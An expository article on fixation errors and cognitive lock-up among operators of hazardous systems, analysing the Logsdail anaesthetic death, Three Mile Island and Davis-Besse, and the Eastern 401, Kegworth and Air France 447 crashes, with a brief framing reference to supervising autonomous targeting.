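# Fixation errors and cognitive lock-up in dynamic fault management, and what they imply for supervising autonomous targeting

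## What fixation and cognitive lock-up mean

A fixation error, or fixation, is a sustained failure to revise a diagnosis or course of action despite available evidence that could have prompted the revision. Cognitive lock-up is a related failure in which a person stays with one fault or task and neglects others that may be more urgent. Most research on the two concerns people who run hazardous systems, such as nuclear plant operators, anesthetists and airline pilots. It also bears on military work, since a person supervising a weapon system that selects targets may have to notice quickly that an early identification was wrong.

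On 18 August 2020 Glenda Logsdail, aged 61, went into an anesthetic room at Milton Keynes University Hospital in England for an emergency appendix operation. A colleague of the consultant anesthetist tried and failed to put a breathing tube into her windpipe. The consultant then placed a tube himself, but it went into her gullet, where it could not carry oxygen to her lungs. As she deteriorated, he concluded that she had anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and treated her for it. He kept to the diagnosis even though she did not improve. Her heart stopped at 15:00. At 15:11 another consultant, answering the cardiac arrest call, put a tube in the right place. Logsdail's circulation returned shortly afterwards, but she had irreversible brain damage and died five days later. In *Glenda Logsdail Prevention of future deaths report*, the coroner, Cummings (2021), called the fixation "contagious".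 The anesthetist was mild-mannered, but his certainty held back colleagues who could see that she was turning blue.

A screen in the room showed evidence that the breathing tube was in the wrong place. According to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Unrecognised oesophageal intubation*, the team monitored the patient throughout with capnography, which continuously measures the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out. A tube in the gullet gives almost no reading. The anesthetist saw the reading drop to nearly nothing and, according to his testimony in the Jersey Evening Post's *Doctor tells inquest breathing tube mistake was ‘grave error’*, began linking symptoms into a picture of anaphylaxis. A junior doctor was watching the wrong monitor. A more experienced colleague asked whether the tube was in the right place, the newspaper reported, but did not follow up.

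Work like this is called dynamic fault management. It means keeping a running system safe while finding and correcting a fault whose effects change over time. A mechanic can switch off an engine to think about what is wrong, but an anesthetist has to keep the patient alive while searching for the cause, and each treatment changes the signs used for the next diagnosis. In many industries automation now runs the process while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed, which is called supervisory control. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the operator then takes over mostly when something is already wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions and more skill than average. The feedback is also ambiguous, because a bad response from the plant may mean that the plant is faulty or that the operator has just misjudged a control action.

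### The criteria for fixation

Much of the later literature uses the account of fixation that Véronique De Keyser and David Woods published in 1990. Evidence about an incident arrives piecemeal, so people form a provisional situation assessment (a working account of what is happening and why), act on it, and update it as they go. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, who restated the account in *Behind Human Error* (1994), write that the first assessment in a fixation tends to fit the partial evidence available early on. The failure comes later, when the incident departs from the expected path and people don't revise their assessment. They miss the contrary evidence, discount it, or reinterpret it to fit. Woods and his co-authors thought that the operating teams in several major accidents had done this, including the team at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

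Behavior must meet two criteria to count as fixation. First, it must persist over time, so a wrong guess that a crew drops at the next reading does not count. Second, cues must have been available, or potentially available, to the people involved that could have led them to revise their diagnosis if noticed and interpreted properly. An operator whose instruments show nothing wrong lacks data and is not fixated. A trainee who has never learned what a flat carbon dioxide trace means is not fixated either, because they cannot interpret the cue.

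Real cases can involve both ignorance and fixation. Logsdail's anesthetist had not heard of a Royal College of Anaesthetists campaign whose slogan was "No Trace = Wrong Place", which suggests some ignorance. The carbon dioxide reading also seems to have fallen before he settled on anaphylaxis, so his first diagnosis fitted the early evidence poorly. But he also skipped the routine review of airway, breathing and circulation, which he certainly knew, and he told the coroner that he had become more and more fixated. He had the opportunity to revise his diagnosis and persisted with it, so "fixation" is a fair description, although the gap in his knowledge made one of the cues weaker than it should have been.

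The second criterion has a deeper problem, which Woods and colleagues raise in a footnote. Someone has to decide which cue should have alerted the crew and when, and there is no agreed standard for this. The cue looks obvious once the right answer is known, even to the people who missed it.

The criteria describe behavior without specifying its cause. A crew may fail to shift attention as the incident unfolds. It may have the relevant knowledge but not recall it, which psychologists call inert knowledge. It may be unable to think of another explanation, or it may prefer one cause that explains everything to two separate faults, a preference that is usually right. Woods and colleagues suggest that fixation may be the downside of thinking that is normally efficient and reliable.

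### Three patterns

De Keyser and Woods described three forms that fixation takes in practice, and anesthetists still teach them.

In the fixation error called "this and nothing else", people stick to one diagnosis or strategy and repeat the same action or recheck the same readings, often aware that nothing is working. *On Reducing Fixation Errors* (Ortega and Nasrullah, 2019) describes a healthy man whose lungs became hard to inflate after a team put in a breathing tube for oral surgery. The team decided his airways had gone into spasm and never considered that the tube might have kinked, and he died from lack of oxygen.

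"Everything but that" looks like the reverse. People have plenty of hypotheses and jump from one action to the next, but never consider the correct explanation. Ortega and Nasrullah give the example of an eight-year-old boy whose intravenous feed contained ten times the prescribed concentration of potassium. His heart stopped, and the team trying to resuscitate him did not think of potassium. This is a looser use of the label than De Keyser and Woods's. It is unclear whether the team had a cue pointing to potassium while there was still time. Without one, the case would be closer to missing data than to fixation.

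In the third pattern, "everything is O.K.", people don't react at all. As signs of trouble accumulate, they explain each one away. For example, an anesthetist might blame a falling oxygen reading on a loose probe, then on a cold finger, then on the monitor.

### Lock-up on a task

The term cognitive lock-up comes from work on operators who face several disturbances at once. In *Cognitive Lockup* (2024), the aviation safety site SKYbrary quotes Moray and Rotenberg's 1989 definition, the tendency of operators "to deal with disturbances sequentially", and adds that pilots are reluctant to leave the current task even for one with a higher priority. In *Developing a Model of Cognitive Lockup for User Interface Engineering*, Mioch, Looije and Neerincx (2010) include in their description the possible consequence of overlooking crucial data from sources that nobody is attending to.

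SKYbrary illustrates the term with Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, which crashed northwest of Miami on 29 December 1972. Its crew was busy with a landing-gear light while the aircraft lost height. The aircraft would still have descended if the crew had diagnosed the light correctly within the first minute but kept working on it, so the pilots needed to switch tasks. Logsdail's anesthetist, by contrast, was already attending to the right patient and the right emergency. He needed to change his diagnosis, and a correct one would have saved the patient.

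Many authors ignore the difference. Woods and colleagues, for example, use "fixation" and "cognitive lockup" interchangeably. This is partly reasonable because the two often occur together. Someone convinced that a fault is nearly solved has little reason to look elsewhere, and not looking elsewhere keeps them from seeing evidence against the diagnosis. But the two need different remedies. An alarm that draws a pilot's attention to the altimeter counters lock-up but doesn't correct a wrong belief about the light.

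### Garden paths and masking

Some problems are much more likely than others to produce fixation. Johnson, Moen and Thompson described one such class in 1988 and named it the garden-path problem. Its early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, and its later cues, usually weaker, point to the right one. An experienced diagnostician uses a few telling symptoms to recall a small part of what he or she knows, rather than searching all of it. When two different faults begin with similar symptoms, the diagnostician recalls the wrong part. Woods and colleagues stress that the person may have all the knowledge needed. The error comes from applying a method that usually works to a case it suits badly.

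A medical case from the pandemic comes close to the definition. *Fatal septic shock due to Capnocytophaga canimorsus bacteremia masquerading as COVID-19 pneumonia* describes a patient with a bacterial blood infection whose rapid COVID-19 test gave a false positive, a strong early cue during a pandemic. The paper attributes the delay in giving antibiotics to fixation, and cites the first hospital's transfer note, which recorded suspected COVID-19 pneumonia and a blocked leg artery.

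Masking is a different source of trouble, in which another fault, a failed instrument or an automatic system hides a fault's symptoms. For example, a controller that tops up a leaking tank keeps the level steady, so an operator watching the level sees no sign of the leak. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, describe an incident during heart surgery in which several things hid the same fault.

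The team was using an electronic controller to drip sodium nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, into the patient. Someone had assembled the device so that the drug could flow freely, but a closed valve downstream blocked the flow and hid the mistake. The controller detected no drops and sounded an alarm. A physician found the closed valve and opened it, and the drug poured through in a continuous stream. The controller still detected no separate drops, so it sounded the same alarm, as if nothing were flowing. By then the patient's blood pressure was falling. The physicians reasonably concluded that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off", which cut the controller's power but left the drug running. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard figures, fell from above 160 to below 60.

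They searched for the cause but passed over the controller because it was off. The sensor hid the chamber where they could have seen the flow, and a foil shield hid the shrinking bag. They turned their attention to the bags on the stand only when they were hanging a bag of another drug to raise the pressure. The patient came to no lasting harm because they had treated the low pressure correctly without knowing its source. Cook and Woods call this disturbance management, which means stabilizing the system first so that diagnosis can come later.

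It is unclear whether they were fixated. They held a false belief for some time and could in principle have seen the bag emptying, but every indication they could easily read supported the belief. Masking removes opportunities to revise a belief, and the more it removes, the less fixation explains why people kept that belief.

### When to revise

Operators cannot reconsider their diagnosis every time a reading disagrees with it, because sensors fail and alarms go off when nothing is wrong. Cook and Woods give the example of a pulse oximeter, the clip that measures oxygen in the blood, which becomes unreliable when circulation is poor and oxygen is low. A reading of 80% may then be an artifact or an accurate report of a patient in danger. They see the same problem with advice from a machine, and ask how much contrary evidence a person should have before overriding it.

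As an invented example, suppose first diagnoses are right in 950 of 1,000 incidents, and an instrument gives a reading that conflicts with the diagnosis in 90% of the incidents where the diagnosis is wrong and 30% of those where it is right. Operators will then see a conflicting reading in 45 of the 50 wrong cases and 285 of the 950 right ones. After one such reading, the diagnosis is still right 86% of the time (285 out of 330), so keeping it is sensible. But if three such instruments, with independent errors, all conflict with the diagnosis, it is more likely wrong than right, because this happens in about 36 of the wrong cases and 26 of the right ones. An operator who judges each reading separately, dismisses it and forgets it will never conclude that the diagnosis is probably wrong, even though each dismissal was reasonable on its own.

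People can also go wrong by revising their diagnosis too readily. Cook and Woods report the case of an elderly patient with a blood clot in the arm, whose anesthetist treated high blood pressure, low oxygen and then low blood pressure as each appeared. He never realized that the patient's high blood sugar and a dose of diuretic were causing a loss of fluid, though he could explain the connection afterwards. A senior colleague who reviewed the case complained of treatment "coming in from each side". Woods and colleagues suggest the case may show an element of what the psychologist Dietrich Dörner called thematic vagabonding, which is jumping from one thread of a problem to another without coordinating them. People can jump between diagnoses in the same way, without testing any of them properly, which is the opposite failure to fixation.

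So the operator needs an assessment firm enough to act on but open to revision, and has to decide how long to wait for more data while the system gets worse. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that there had been little study of how practitioners manage this conflict. Ortega and Nasrullah advise anesthetists to suspect an artifact only after considering every other explanation. That is sound advice when a check takes seconds and the patient may be dying, but an operator facing many alarms, most of them false, could hardly follow it.

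### What each kind of evidence can show

Accident reports and inquests record real events, often to the minute, and show that fixation happens and can kill, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Investigators usually start work after harm or a near miss, so their reports leave out crews who stuck to a first diagnosis in the same way and turned out to be right. Cook and Woods note that surveys attribute between 70% and 82% of anesthetic incidents to the human element, and they regard such attributions as judgments people make already knowing the outcome. Larger collections of incident reports give more variety, but someone still has to infer what the people involved were thinking. For example, one classification in *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* depends on the assumption that an anesthesiologist "presumably" knew which surgical technique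 was coming.

In a full-scale simulator, the researcher sets the fault, knows when each cue appeared, and can put many crews through the same incident. But participants expect something to go wrong, no lives are at risk, and samples are usually small. *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a randomized trial with doctors in a simulated anesthetic emergency, found that how the handover was framed made no difference to how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis. This result is evidence against a large framing effect in that scenario, but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

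Laboratory experiments can isolate one cause, such as the difficulty of switching tasks, but they use simpler work and less experienced people. Woods and colleagues doubt that biases found in college students doing artificial tasks explain much about disasters, particularly when the researchers have not studied the disasters in detail. Formal models can show that a few assumptions about attention and belief are enough to produce fixation, though different assumptions might produce it equally well. Trials of remedies most need a comparison group, because crews that do better after training may have improved through practice alone.

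## The Three Mile Island accident record

The Three Mile Island accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 in one of the Pennsylvania plant's two reactors. Woods and colleagues count it as a case of fixation. Two official inquiries later reconstructed it almost minute by minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, conducted one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set up the other, and Rogovin and Frampton's *Three Mile Island* reports its findings. Both inquiries found that a valve had stuck open and that coolant escaped through it for more than two hours while the crew believed it was shut.

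### The parts of the plant

A reactor of this type heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid far above its normal boiling point. Pumps drive this water, the reactor coolant, past the fuel and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the coolant must keep covering it. At Three Mile Island, this heat was about 160 megawatts at first and 33 megawatts an hour later.

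The pressurizer is a tank connected to the coolant loop, with water in its lower part and a cushion of steam above. Operators use the steam to control the system's pressure, and at Three Mile Island they also used the tank's water level to judge how much coolant the system held. If the tank fills completely, the cushion disappears and a slight rise in temperature can send the pressure up sharply. Operators call this "going solid", and they had been trained to avoid it.

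A relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens automatically when the pressure gets too high and discharges into a drain tank. A block valve in the same line lets operators stop the flow if the relief valve sticks open. If the pressure falls too low, emergency injection starts automatically, and large pumps force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system.

### From the stuck valve to the closed block valve

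The first fault was minor and lay outside the reactor. The pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, the turbine shut down, and the coolant heated up. Three seconds later the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) and the relief valve opened, as designed. The reactor shut itself down five seconds after that. Thirteen seconds after the pumps stopped, the pressure had dropped to 2,205 psi, the point at which the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. The valve's lamp in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators on duty, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, took this to mean that the valve had closed and that they were dealing with an ordinary turbine shutdown.

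At 30 seconds an alarm registered a high temperature in the pipe leading from the relief valve. This was poor evidence that the valve was still open. Rogovin and Frampton point out that the valve had just opened normally, and that it or a neighboring safety valve had been leaking before the accident, so the pipe would have been hot anyway. The alarm was also printed minutes late because more than 100 alarms a minute were coming in and the printer needed four seconds for each line.

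Two minutes into the accident, the pressure fell to 1,600 psi and emergency injection started. The water level in the pressurizer was already rising and continued to, and the crew concluded that the pumps were overfilling the system. Frederick later testified that the rapid rise had made him think the injection was excessive. About two and a half minutes after injection began, he shut down one pump and throttled the other, reducing the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew also drained coolant faster.

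Pressure should rise as the system fills, but it was falling. The crew saw the mismatch and could not explain it. By about six minutes into the accident, the pressure was low enough for coolant to boil. The steam pushed water from the rest of the system up into the pressurizer, so the level there was high even though the system was losing water. The President's Commission concluded that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

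Meanwhile the crew corrected another wrong belief. Emergency pumps had started, but no water reached the steam generators, and an operator at first blamed automatic valves that seemed slow to open. At eight minutes someone noticed that two other valves in the lines were closed, and Faust opened them. The crew had overlooked the indicator lights for these valves, one of which was under a maintenance tag. The lights showed the valves' actual positions, so the crew abandoned the earlier explanation once someone looked at them.

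No light showed that the relief valve was stuck open, and the other signs of a leak were scattered. The drain tank overflowed, and 15 minutes into the accident its disk burst, which was there to protect the tank from excess pressure. Water collected in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. The drain tank's gauges were behind the main panels, where the operators couldn't see them.

At 25 minutes the operators got a computer printout showing the relief valve's outlet pipe at 285°F (141°C). One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, testified that he had seen readings of about 198°F in the logs and remembered some just over 200°F. He attributed the heat partly to the known leak and partly to the valve's normal opening, after which he expected the pipe to cool slowly. He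 remembered the readings that morning as around 230°F. The crew took another reading at 27 minutes. Rogovin and Frampton infer that about 30 to 40 minutes into the accident, operators went behind the panels to look at the gauges there and did not recognize what they meant.

At about this time Frederick learned that the sump held more than six feet of water. He recommended stopping the sump pumps, because he did not know where the water came from and it might be radioactive. That was a sensible precaution, but the crew did not then trace the water to its source.

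Shortly after 5 a.m. the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam along with water. The crew feared the shaking would break the pumps or the pipes, and stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the others at 5:41. The mixture of steam and water had still been cooling the fuel, and its circulation now dropped drastically. Someone closed the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. By then the top of the core was out of the water. The President's Commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

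### Who closed the block valve

The testimony conflicts on what led the operators to close the block valve. Leland Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer at the site, said he had asked about the valve during a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, did not know whether it was shut and sent someone to find out. Rogers soon heard that it was shut, which could mean that someone had found it that way or had just closed it. Frederick testified that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that he and his fellow operators closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

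Rogers and the incoming supervisor were both fresh observers, people who join after the first diagnosis and had no part in forming it. Frederick's other account includes no fresh observer. A newcomer probably did prompt the closing, since two of the three accounts include one and Woods and colleagues report that breaking a fixation usually takes a person with a fresh point of view. Because this inference relies partly on their finding, citing Three Mile Island as further support for it would be circular.

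Kunder is a counterexample in the same control room. He arrived at about 4:45 expecting a routine shutdown and was immediately surprised by the combination of high pressurizer level and low pressure, which he had never seen. Although he had taken no part in the first diagnosis, the relief valve stayed open for another hour and a half. A fresh observer may therefore notice that something is wrong without identifying the fault, which matters for the trials of fresh observers as a remedy.

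Closing the valve does not prove that anyone had changed the diagnosis. A crew that understood it had been losing coolant for two hours would have had strong reason to restore injection immediately, but full injection did not resume until about 7:20, and it then ran for only 18 minutes.

### The precursor at Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A false signal cut off the feedwater to one steam generator, and the relief valve opened. An NRC account records nine open and close signals in the next 40 seconds, and the valve stuck open after one of them. The pressure dropped from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to another NRC summary, while the pressurizer level rose to its maximum.

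Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty during the Davis-Besse event, describes it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. He and four other licensed operators also stopped emergency injection when they saw the level rise, and none of the five objected. They then realized that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* puts this at about 25 minutes, and the President's Commission at about 20. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

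People in several organizations saw the danger. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have come out of the water. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this mistake. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analyzed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. His analysis reached both the manufacturer and the NRC, but the President's Commission found that neither warned the companies running the plants.

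Derivan gives some idea of why. On 1 November 1977 Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo noting that the Davis-Besse operators had stopped injection without regard to the pressure. He suggested guidelines, but he was writing to his superiors and asked only for their thoughts. His colleague Walters replied nine days later that the operators had responded correctly, given their training. Walters and the company's training department assumed that pressure and pressurizer level move in the same direction when a reactor loses coolant. This holds for a leak from the water-filled part of the system, but when the leak is in the steam space at the top of the pressurizer, the level can rise as the pressure falls.

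Walters kept the assumption with a written report of the event in front of him and no alarms going off around him, which suggests that stress in the control room was not what made it persuasive. Derivan adds that operators could fail the company's certification exam for breaking the rule against overfilling. He also argues that both inquiries deliberately avoided blaming the manufacturer, partly because of a coming lawsuit, but he describes some of this as speculation. The commission did say that the operators' training was deficient and that the manufacturer had disregarded earlier warnings. Derivan's account of what his crew did is better evidence than his account of the investigators' motives, though he wrote it decades later and in defense of the operators.

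### Separating the garden path from the mask

Training misled the Three Mile Island crew about how much water they had, and the lamp misled them about where it was going.

The pressurizer level was a garden-path cue. It appeared early, was easy to read, and suggested, plausibly but wrongly, that the system was too full. The cues to the right answer came later and were weaker. They included a hot pipe, which was often hot anyway, and gauges behind a panel. But the operators also lacked knowledge they needed, which is not typical of garden-path problems. They had never learned that a leak at the top of the pressurizer could raise its level, because their trainers did not know it either.

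The lamp is an example of masking even though it worked as designed, because it did not show the crew what they most needed to know, that the relief valve was still open. The old leak also masked the fault. It had accustomed the operators to temperatures close to the procedure's limit, so a reading that should have alarmed them looked routine.

Davis-Besse helps to show that these were separate problems. According to Derivan, his crew remained reluctant to restart injection even after they understood why the level was off the scale, solely because of the level reading and their training. They were still on the garden path after the mask had gone. A lamp connected to the valve itself would probably have led the Three Mile Island crew to close the block valve within minutes. It would not have helped a crew facing a leak in the steam space that no block valve could stop, because they would still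 have cut the injection.

### Whether "fixation" is a verdict of hindsight

Readers of this record know that the valve was open, so every hot pipe and full sump looks like a clue. Woods and colleagues review experiments on this effect. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who had learned the outcome judged it more likely than those who had not, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anesthesiologists consistently rated care as substandard when the patient came to harm and as acceptable when the same care had a neutral outcome. Warning people about the bias does little to remove it. An inquiry may therefore pick out the few alarms that turned out to matter from a hundred, and then ask why the crew did not do the same. On this view, the operators held a reasonable belief that happened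 to be false, and it is called "fixation" only because they were unlucky.

The second criterion for fixation, that the crew had opportunities to revise their assessment, can be applied to each cue. The alarm at 30 seconds was not such an opportunity, because it would have sounded either way. The falling pressure was in plain view, but it was not an opportunity either, because the crew had not learned what it meant when the level was rising. The drain tank gauges were a weak cue in the first few minutes, because the tank was already warm from the old leak.

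Between 25 and 40 minutes into the accident, the evidence for an open relief valve became stronger. Explaining how a different outcome could have come about reduces hindsight bias, so suppose that the valve had closed and the old leak had merely got somewhat worse. That would account for a warm pipe, but hardly for 285°F, when Zewe remembered nothing much above 200°F from ordinary days, and still less for a burst disk and six feet of water in the sump. Rogovin and Frampton judged that the evidence of an open valve was sufficient by the time of the 25-minute reading. Their computer analysis indicated that closing the block valve then would have stopped the accident before serious damage to the fuel. They also cite the lack of damage at Davis-Besse, which is weaker support because that reactor had so little heat to remove.

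Rogovin and Frampton also knew the outcome, so their judgment needs to be checked against a standard that doesn't depend on it. The 200°F limit is one such standard because it predates the accident, but the plant had been running so close to the limit that crossing it meant much less. De Keyser and Woods proposed another, the neutral observer criterion, which compares what people did with what similar practitioners, not knowing the outcome, did or would have done at the same point.

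The Davis-Besse crew come close to being neutral observers. They also cut the injection, so trained operators responded to that level in this way, and the error is better described as mistaken knowledge than as fixation. But they found the open valve within about 25 minutes, which shows that operators with much the same training could revise their belief. However, they were only one crew, and their relief valve had behaved more oddly before it stuck. If nine crews in ten would have missed the valve at Three Mile Island, the fault would lie mostly with the control room.

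"Fixation" therefore fits the crew's belief that the relief valve had closed, which they kept for nearly two hours after they had good reason to doubt it. It does not fit the first few minutes or the decision to cut injection.

The accident alone proves that a licensed crew can fixate in a real emergency, even with colleagues arriving to help. It doesn't show which cause mattered most, because the misleading valve indicator, the old leak, the hidden gauges, the flood of alarms and the rule about overfilling were all present at once. Isolating the effect of such an indicator requires a simulator.

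## Accident reports from cockpits

Much of the evidence about the Three Mile Island control room comes from the operators' memories. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, so investigators can often match a crew's words to the state of the aircraft at that second. The recorders can't capture where a pilot was looking or what he believed.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

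The flight approached Miami on the night of 29 December 1972 with 176 people aboard. When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light for the nose wheel did not come on. At 23:34:05 they told the tower they would have to circle, and climbed to 2,000 feet. The timeline comes from *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

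At 23:36:04 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay under the flight deck to look at the nose gear through an optical sight. A maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit later went down to help. The two pilots still in the cockpit were both occupied with the lens.

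At 23:37:24 the aircraft dipped by 100 feet. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed against the control wheel as he turned to speak to the second officer. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two autopilots was on, released the altitude hold. The autopilot then held the aircraft's attitude but no longer its altitude, and the only normal signs of the change were a light going out and the letters "ALT" disappearing. The pilots took about 30 seconds to notice and correct the dip. Starting 160 seconds before the crash, someone reduced engine power in several steps. The NTSB believed one or both pilots did this deliberately to control the speed, most probably checking only the airspeed indicators. With the altitude hold off, the aircraft began to descend.

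At 23:40:38 a half-second chime signaled that the aircraft was 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or raised the nose. The captain and first officer were having a two-minute discussion about how the lens of the nose-gear light might have been put in wrongly. At 23:41:40 a controller, who had just seen a height of 900 feet on his radar display, asked how things were "comin' along". He did not mention the height, because his equipment sometimes showed false readings for a few sweeps, and the crew's prompt request to turn back reassured him. At 23:42:05 the first officer remarked, "We did something to the altitude." Two seconds later he asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet, and the captain exclaimed, "Hey, what's happening here?" Five seconds later the aircraft hit the Everglades, and 101 people died. Apart from the nose-gear light, whose two bulbs had burned out,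 the NTSB found no failure in the aircraft that had contributed to the crash.

The crew did not know whether the bulb or the gear had failed and were trying to find out in two sensible ways, so they had not fixated on a diagnosis of the light. Their mistake about the altitude is better described as cognitive lock-up. For more than two minutes they assumed that the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet while the altimeters in front of them showed otherwise. Read literally, that meets both criteria for fixation, but there is no sign that they saw the contrary evidence and explained it away, and the first officer seems to have dropped the assumption within seconds of noticing the altitude. The chime came 94 seconds before impact and the controller's question 32 seconds before. If the controller had asked about their altitude, they would probably have looked, though perhaps too late to save the aircraft.

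The NTSB named the crew's failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and found that the captain had not ensured that one pilot was always watching the flight. It also heard testimony that pilots relied on autopilots more than the designers had expected. Eastern's rules barred pilots from flying in the mode the autopilot had reverted to, so the crew had little chance to learn how easily light pressure on the controls would change the aircraft's path.

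### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was flying from London to Belfast with 126 people aboard. At 20:05:05, as it climbed through 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through its compressor repeatedly broke down. The aircraft shook, and a smell of burning reached the flight deck. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) gives the findings of the British investigation, which Trimble led.

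The captain switched off the autopilot, took control and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." Nineteen seconds after the shaking began, the captain told him to throttle it back. The right engine was running normally. The aircraft had meanwhile rolled 16 degrees to the left, a possible sign of lost power on that side, and the captain had not corrected it.

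Neither pilot could fully explain the choice afterwards. The first officer did not remember what he had seen on the instruments. The captain said he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed took its air mostly from the right engine. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much effect in so short a time and thinks the captain more likely accepted the first officer's assessment.

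The shaking stopped within two seconds of the right throttle closing. Just before closing it, the crew had disconnected the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically. They credited the closed throttle, but Trimble concludes that disconnecting the autothrottle most probably stopped the left engine from surging. The captain ordered a shutdown but then held off, remarking that the engine seemed to be running all right. The first officer observed that they had stabilized but still had the smoke. Two minutes and seven seconds after the vibration started, they cut off the right engine's fuel. The smoke and smell then cleared, and the captain later said that this had finally convinced him.

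Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004), in *When Mental Models Go Wrong*, build their analysis on this coincidence. They argue that people controlling a fast-changing system assume they understand it correctly as long as events turn out as they expect. Even if an expected event happens for an unrelated reason, people take it as confirmation and search less hard for contrary evidence. This explains why a reasonable test did so much harm. Trimble notes that throttling back each engine in turn would have been an appropriate way to find the source of the vibration if the instruments had given no clear answer. The crew throttled back only the right engine. If they had reopened its throttle, they would probably have found that the shaking did not return.

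The pilots had other chances to revise their diagnosis. The left engine's vibration gauge reached the top of its scale within two seconds of the blade failure and stayed there for about three minutes, and that engine's fuel flow was erratic. Neither pilot noticed the gauge, which had a small illuminated pointer on a secondary display and no warning light. The captain seems to have known that older gauges of this kind performed poorly, and neither pilot had been taught that the gauge could help identify a damaged engine.

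The people in the cabin had better evidence, since many passengers and the three flight attendants at the back saw fire or sparks coming from the left engine. When the captain announced that the trouble was in the right engine, many of those passengers were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. The attendants who had seen the fire later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

At 20:12:28 the captain began to review the emergency, asking, "Now what indications did we actually get?" A radio message interrupted him and he did not return to the question. By then the vibration reading had fallen and no other instrument showed the damage, so a review of the current readings might not have helped. At 20:20:03 he increased power on the left engine and the vibration again reached its maximum, but neither pilot commented. The engine delivered the power he wanted, which must have reassured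 him. At 20:23:49, 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, the engine failed. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway 54 seconds later, and 47 people died.

Kegworth is an unusual garden-path problem because the strong misleading cue came after the first mistake, which Trimble attributes to haste. The engine instruments had pointed to the left engine from the start. The crew produced the misleading cue themselves by closing the throttle.

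The first 19 seconds are too short to count as fixation. But the crew then kept the wrong diagnosis for more than 18 minutes, despite twice having a maximum reading in front of them, and that can fairly be called fixation. The display and the training were partly to blame. Trimble thought the error would probably not have happened if the gauge had included a visual warning.

No other crew provides as good a comparison for Kegworth as the Davis-Besse crew did for Three Mile Island. Trimble describes two bird strikes after Kegworth, in June 1989 and January 1990, on 737s with the same type of gauge. Both crews throttled back the damaged engine, but they may have learned from Kegworth. Their gauges also showed little or nothing at first, although the pilots could feel vibration. A pilot who checked the gauge only once, early on, could therefore have concluded that a damaged engine was sound.

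### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. At 02:10:05 ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right seat said, "I have the controls," and pulled the nose up. Eleven seconds later his colleague said, "we've lost the speeds." According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any pitch correction, and needed only moderate inputs to keep the wings level. Instead it climbed steeply and lost speed. The second copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

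A continuous stall warning began at 02:10:51. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A synthetic voice repeated the word "stall" for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all the speed displays became valid again and showed 185 knots, about 90 knots slower than before the failure. By then the crew had little reason to trust them. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

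The captain came back at about 02:11:42, and within seconds the stall warning stopped because the measured airspeed had dropped below 60 knots, which the system treated as invalid. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, far deeper in the stall than when the warning began. Roughly half a minute later the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, which made the speeds valid again and brought the warning back. The aircraft hit the sea at about 02:14:28, and everyone aboard died.

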